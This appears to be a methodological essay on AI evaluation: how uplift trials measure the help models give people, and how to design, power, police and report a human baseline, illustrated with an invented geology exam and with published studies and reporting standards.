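A model's score counts the questions that the model gets right. The help it gives is the difference between what a person achieves with it and what the same person would achieve without it. On a written exam, this can be put as

help = u · G − v · B,

where *G* is the number of questions that only the model would get right, and *B* the number that only the person would get right. The person adopts the model's answer on a share *u* of the first kind and a share *v* of the second.

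In the invented geology exam of 40 questions, the untrained bookkeeper got 12 right and the model got 28. Suppose they both got the same 10 right, so that only the model was right on 18 questions (G) and only the bookkeeper was right on 2 (B). If she accepts the model's answer on half of each group, she gains 9 and loses 1. She ends up with 20, which is 8 fewer than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on many of their tests. On one molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

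A model that also gets 12 questions right looks comparable to the bookkeeper. If they are the same 12 questions, the model can't help her. If they are 12 different ones, G and B are both 12. A bookkeeper who can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts half of each, gains 6 questions and loses 6. One who accepts three-quarters of the good advice and a quarter of the bad gains 9 and loses 3. A model with a novice's score can therefore be useful to a novice. Even a model with an expert's score may add little if the novice doesn't know when to believe it.

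The formula leaves out questions that neither the novice nor the model would get right alone but that they might solve together. This may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Novices with models scored 27.8% on 18 of its questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full.

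In a laboratory, a person also has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. METR explains that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. Yet those who uploaded more images, or used the models more, were no more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

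Many commentators took the low success rates as evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with choices that people could make at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

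Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the wrong choices to bad advice from the models. They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly at the computer might also have failed at the bench. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers, in which case 41% would be too high an estimate for everyone else. Even so, part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure of the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

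Both trials used models from 2025, so neither measures how much current models help. Such delays are common. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. A tester can run an old exam on a new model in an afternoon, but must recruit new participants to find out whether the model helps people more than older ones did.

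One cheaper design gives people different models for the same task. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers rather than novices used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a computer program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. This design measures how much more one model helps than another, but measuring how much either helps compared with no model would require a third group.

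## How to design and report a human baseline

People in a human baseline don't use the model, so a tester can compare their scores with those of many models. Any flaw in the baseline's design then affects every comparison. A hypothetical study of a short course can illustrate the main design choices, roughly in the order a tester makes them.

### The claim and the syllabus

The tester begins by writing down the claim that the results are meant to support. For example, the claim might be that a model with a short syllabus in its prompt applies the syllabus at least as well as adults with no geology training who have the same pages in front of them. This claim determines whom to recruit and what they may consult. It also needs a margin, set before the test. In this example, the model counts as doing "at least as well" if it scores no more than 5 points below the adults.

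The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends a similar order in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide to automated tests of language models. Testers should settle why they are testing, then define the construct, and only then choose the questions. In the invented study, the construct is the ability to apply unfamiliar written rules. The tester makes the rules up because a model has stored far more knowledge of real geology than an untrained person has, and that knowledge would interfere with the test.

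The syllabus has two parts of eight pages each. Part A is a code for sorting stones into 12 classes, and Part B is a similar code for soils. For example, a stone that fizzes in vinegar but can't scratch glass belongs in class K, unless it is layered, in which case it belongs in class M. One question describes a layered stone that fizzes in vinegar and leaves no mark on a window, so the answer is M. Someone who guesses among the 12 classes will be right about 8% of the time.

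The tester writes 160 questions, in two sets of 40 for each part, and bases each question on a different stone or soil. Peh and colleagues explain that several questions about one case are better treated as a single unit, so ten questions about the same stone would provide much less information than ten about different stones. A few people from the intended population then try the questions so that the tester can remove confusing ones and set the time limits.

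### Recruiting and screening

The study needs 120 adults who have never taken a geology course. An advert for "people who know no geology" would encourage applicants to say they know none just to qualify, so the tester asks about training in ten subjects without revealing which one matters. The tester also records each person's other education. The tester shouldn't screen people by their scores on similar questions, because that would raise the baseline.

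The right test-takers are sometimes too expensive or impossible to recruit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how much AI helps people. One had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers and have to use students or professionals as stand-ins. A tester who makes such a substitution should change the claim to match, for example by reporting that a score came from law students rather than lawyers.

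### Four tests per person

Everyone takes a closed-book and an open-book test before the course, and both again afterwards. The difficulty is that an open-book test lets people read the syllabus. If they then took a closed-book test on the same material, it would no longer measure what they knew before the course. The tester avoids this by giving each person the closed-book tests on one part and the open-book tests on the other. One person's schedule might look like this:

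| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Part A, set 1 | Part B, set 1 |
| After the course | Part A, set 2 | Part B, set 2 |

Half of the people do the parts in reverse order, half start with set 2 instead of set 1, and half take the open-book test first in each session. Combining these three choices gives eight schedules, with 15 people on each. If one set of questions is harder, or people tire during the second test, the effect is spread evenly over the conditions.

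This design could still inflate people's second open-book score, because by the end they have spent extra time reading the part they were tested on with the book open. The effect is probably small, since people in the St. Louis experiments did as well with a passage they had never seen as with one they had already read.

People get 40 minutes for each closed-book test and 80 minutes for each open-book test, provided the pilot shows that nearly everyone can finish. The tester records how long they take. The course lasts three hours, and its teacher hasn't seen the questions. The main claim doesn't depend on how much people improve, so the study doesn't need a comparison group that skips the course.

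Each participant spends seven hours in total and receives £20 an hour plus 25p for every correct answer. The bonus is per answer because a bonus for reaching a threshold, such as 70%, would not encourage someone who expected to score 40%. But any bonus for correct answers also gives people a reason to cheat.

### Checking for AI use

How often participants secretly use a chatbot depends heavily on the platform they are recruited from. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys about drones and privacy with 250 people in the summer of 2025. Fewer than 10% of those on Prolific appeared to have used a language model for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so screening by approval rate does little to prevent chatbot use.

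Records of copying and pasting were a relatively reliable sign of AI use. Traditional attention checks are much less useful because models can pass them. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data, although such measures reduced AI use. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI seemed to have used it, but the request may have made little difference because so few people on Prolific used AI anyway.

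Nobody knows the true rates, because the researchers couldn't confirm who had used a model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that automated classifiers, behavioural signs and people's own admissions lead to different estimates. An exam with short answers is even harder to police than a survey, because a person can photograph the question with a phone and type a single letter, leaving no pasted text to find.

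The invented study therefore takes place in a supervised room, with phones locked away and the syllabus on paper. Where this is impractical, the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest lending people restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. They also suggest letting people admit after the test, without penalty, that they used AI, and leaving out their data. The tester should set the exclusion rules in advance and report the scores with and without the excluded people.

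### Which people to compare with which model

The model answers all 160 questions under three conditions: with no material, with the relevant part of the syllabus in its prompt, and with live web search but no syllabus. The tester develops the prompts on separate practice questions, because adjusting them on the real ones would inflate the model's score. The human test-takers also try a few of the practice questions, so that unfamiliarity with the answer format doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

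The tester should also record the exact version of the model and finish all three conditions within a few days. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although the model's name hadn't changed.

With four human conditions and three for the model, a tester could make 12 comparisons, but few of them are fair:

| Model | People | Question that the comparison answers |
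|---|---|---|
| No material | Before the course, closed-book | Can anyone answer without the syllabus? |
| Syllabus in the prompt | Before the course, open-book | Who applies an unfamiliar text better? |
| Syllabus in the prompt | After the course, open-book | Does the model match people who have also had teaching? |
| No fair partner | After the course, closed-book | How much do people remember from the course? |
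| Live search | No fair partner | Does the web help with these questions? |

The main claim depends on the comparison in the second row, where neither side has studied the syllabus but both have it during the test. In the third row, only the people have had three hours of teaching. A model that still matches them has done well, but if it falls short, the teaching may be the reason.

Comparing the model and the people with no material only checks the questions. Both should score near 8%, and scores that low can't show that they are equally good. If either scores much higher, some answers can be worked out from general knowledge, and the tester needs to rewrite those questions.

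People who took the course and then take the exam without the syllabus have no fair counterpart among the model's tests, because the model never took the course. Creating one would require training the model further on the syllabus and then testing it without the text. The model with live search has no human counterpart, because none of the people could use the internet. A separate group with web access but no chatbots would provide one. In this study, the syllabus isn't online, so search should hardly help, and a high score would suggest that the syllabus had leaked.

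Some of these comparisons would change if the syllabus covered real geology. The model's score with no material would then measure its stored knowledge. The tester could compare that score with people's closed-book scores after the course to see whether the model already knows what the course teaches.

### How many people

The tester has to choose the number of people before recruiting, and can easily overestimate how much information their answers will provide. In each human condition, 30 people answer each set of 40 questions, giving 1,200 answers. If these were independent, the 95% interval for a score near 50% would be about ±3 points. But a person who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right, so 40 answers from one person give less information about people in general than 40 answers from different people.

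The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions per person and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 1,200 answers are then worth only 1,200 / 4.9, or about 245, and the interval widens to about ±6 points.

At an average score of 50%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that people's underlying scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points, close to the 15 points among the British mathematics students. The table shows the effect of changing the number of people or questions while the correlation stays at 0.1.

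| People | Questions each | Answers | Effective answers | Interval near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 245 | ±6.3 points |
| 30 | 80 | 2,400 | 270 | ±6.0 points |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 490 | ±4.4 points |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 632 | ±3.9 points |
| 120 | 40 | 4,800 | 980 | ±3.1 points |

Doubling the number of questions for 30 people hardly improves the estimate. However many questions they answered, their answers would never provide more information than 300 independent ones. Recruiting more people is far more effective, and 120 people answering ten questions each give a better estimate than 30 people answering 80 each.

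The full study has 120 people in each condition, so its interval is about ±3 points. With a 5-point margin, the tester can support the claim only if the model scores no more than about 2 points below the people.

This calculation treats the questions as fixed, but they are a sample too. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions the tester could have asked. The second has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

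Suppose questions vary in difficulty, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Using only 40 questions then adds an uncertainty of about ±6 points. Together with the ±6 from having only 30 people, this gives a total of about ±9. For the full study, with 160 questions and 120 people, the total is about ±4.

If the model and the people answer the same questions, some of this uncertainty cancels out, because a hard set lowers both scores. But this works only if the same questions are hard for both. In results from 22 models on GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between a question's difficulty for the models and the difficulty label its writer gave it. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty. It is safest to report the narrower interval as applying to these 160 questions, and the wider one as applying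 to questions of this kind.

### Marking and analysis

A script can mark the class letters in this study. If the questions also asked for reasons, the tester would have to type up everyone's answers in the same format and mix the model's in. Some markers are stricter than others, and Peh and colleagues note that how strict a marker is can drift over time. Each marker should therefore get a random mixture of human and model answers, and two people should mark some of the same answers to check that they agree.

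Before seeing any results, the tester publishes the main comparison, the margin, the exclusion rules and the analysis method. A simple way to calculate the interval is to draw 120 people at random from the study, allowing repeats, work out their average score, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Drawing people rather than single answers keeps each person's 40 answers together, which matters because those answers are not independent. For the wider interval, the tester also draws questions at random.

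### What to report

The most detailed requirements for reporting a human baseline are in STREAM, the 2025 standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum for each item and a higher level for full credit:

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the tester recruited them, and any likely bias |
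| Their scores | Summary figures | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those figures, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and the time people actually took |
| If there is no baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the score | Support for the reason, and the limits of the alternative |

The developer's report must include the details of the human baseline even if someone else collected it. To earn full credit, a report on the invented study would have to disclose, for example, that all the participants lived near one city and that they read the syllabus on paper while the model received it as text.

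McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons for having no baseline to be either that collecting one is too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or that it would be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models already far outscore experts. The developer then has to provide another point of comparison. A developer whose model isn't among the most capable can compare it with one that is. Developers can also ask a panel of experts in advance what score would worry them. If developers compare models only with other models, each new one can look like a small step up while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

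STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could get full credit for fully describing a poor baseline. But readers could at least see that it was poor, which they often can't do now, as Kang and colleagues showed in their audit of benchmark reports.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM's 23 criteria cover much more than human baselines. Eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question. For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20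 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

The o3 and Claude reports gave human scores for a virology test, but the Gemini report compared the model only with earlier versions of Gemini. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results on six tests with published expert scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which readers couldn't have learned from the Gemini report.

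One of the added scores also shows the risk of borrowing a baseline. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to select only one, which is much easier. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to select one option, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when they had to select every correct one.

Two other guides cover the whole process of testing a model but give less detail on human baselines. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), on general-purpose AI, gives advice for each stage, from design through implementation and execution to documentation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, this advice includes registering the analysis in advance, specifying the prompts and computing budget, and providing baseline scores for comparison. The guide also covers trials that measure how much a model helps people.

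The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has only a few lines on human baselines. It says they help testers judge whether a score such as 10% is good or bad, and that they must themselves be "statistically robust". Its more practical advice is about testing the model, such as keeping the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final score. It suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions for adjustment as a starting point, though it says the absolute number matters more. In a study with a human baseline, setting aside that many would waste expensive human answers, so it makes more sense to write extra questions for adjusting prompts and leave them out of the human test. The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, so testers need other sources for both.

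### Cost, delay and reuse

Good human baselines are slow and expensive. In the invented study, 840 hours at £20 an hour cost £16,800, plus £2,400 in bonuses if people average half marks. This excludes the teacher, the rooms and the months of preparation, during which developers may release several models. A tester with less money can still test 30 people, which is enough to establish a 20-point difference but not a 3-point one.

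Still, a human baseline can be reused for new models, unlike a trial of how much a model helps people, which needs new participants for each one. If the questions stay secret, the tester can give them to each new model and compare its scores with the same human scores. Spread over 20 models, the £19,200 cost comes to £960 per model.

Peh and colleagues explain that secure exam programmes for people already publish their specifications and the evidence for their validity, but not the questions. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a similar service for AI. Outside experts submit unpublished data and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without giving the developers the data. In July 2026 the service had three tests and results from one model, so it has not yet been shown to work on a large scale.

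Exam questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because every test sends them there. The tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them, or a host that runs the model on its own servers. Keeping the questions secret also prevents readers from finding mistakes in them and in the answer key. Publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent reviewer see the rest would reduce this problem.

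Some human scores go out of date even if the questions stay secret. A closed-book score, or one from people who had only a printed syllabus, should remain useful for years, because untrained adults are unlikely to get much better at sorting imaginary stones. A score from people with internet access goes out of date much faster, because search engines now include AI answers and people are getting better at using them. The tester can check whether a score still holds by giving the old questions to a small new group every year or two. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer distinguish between them, even though the human scores are still accurate, so the tester needs harder questions and new people to answer them.
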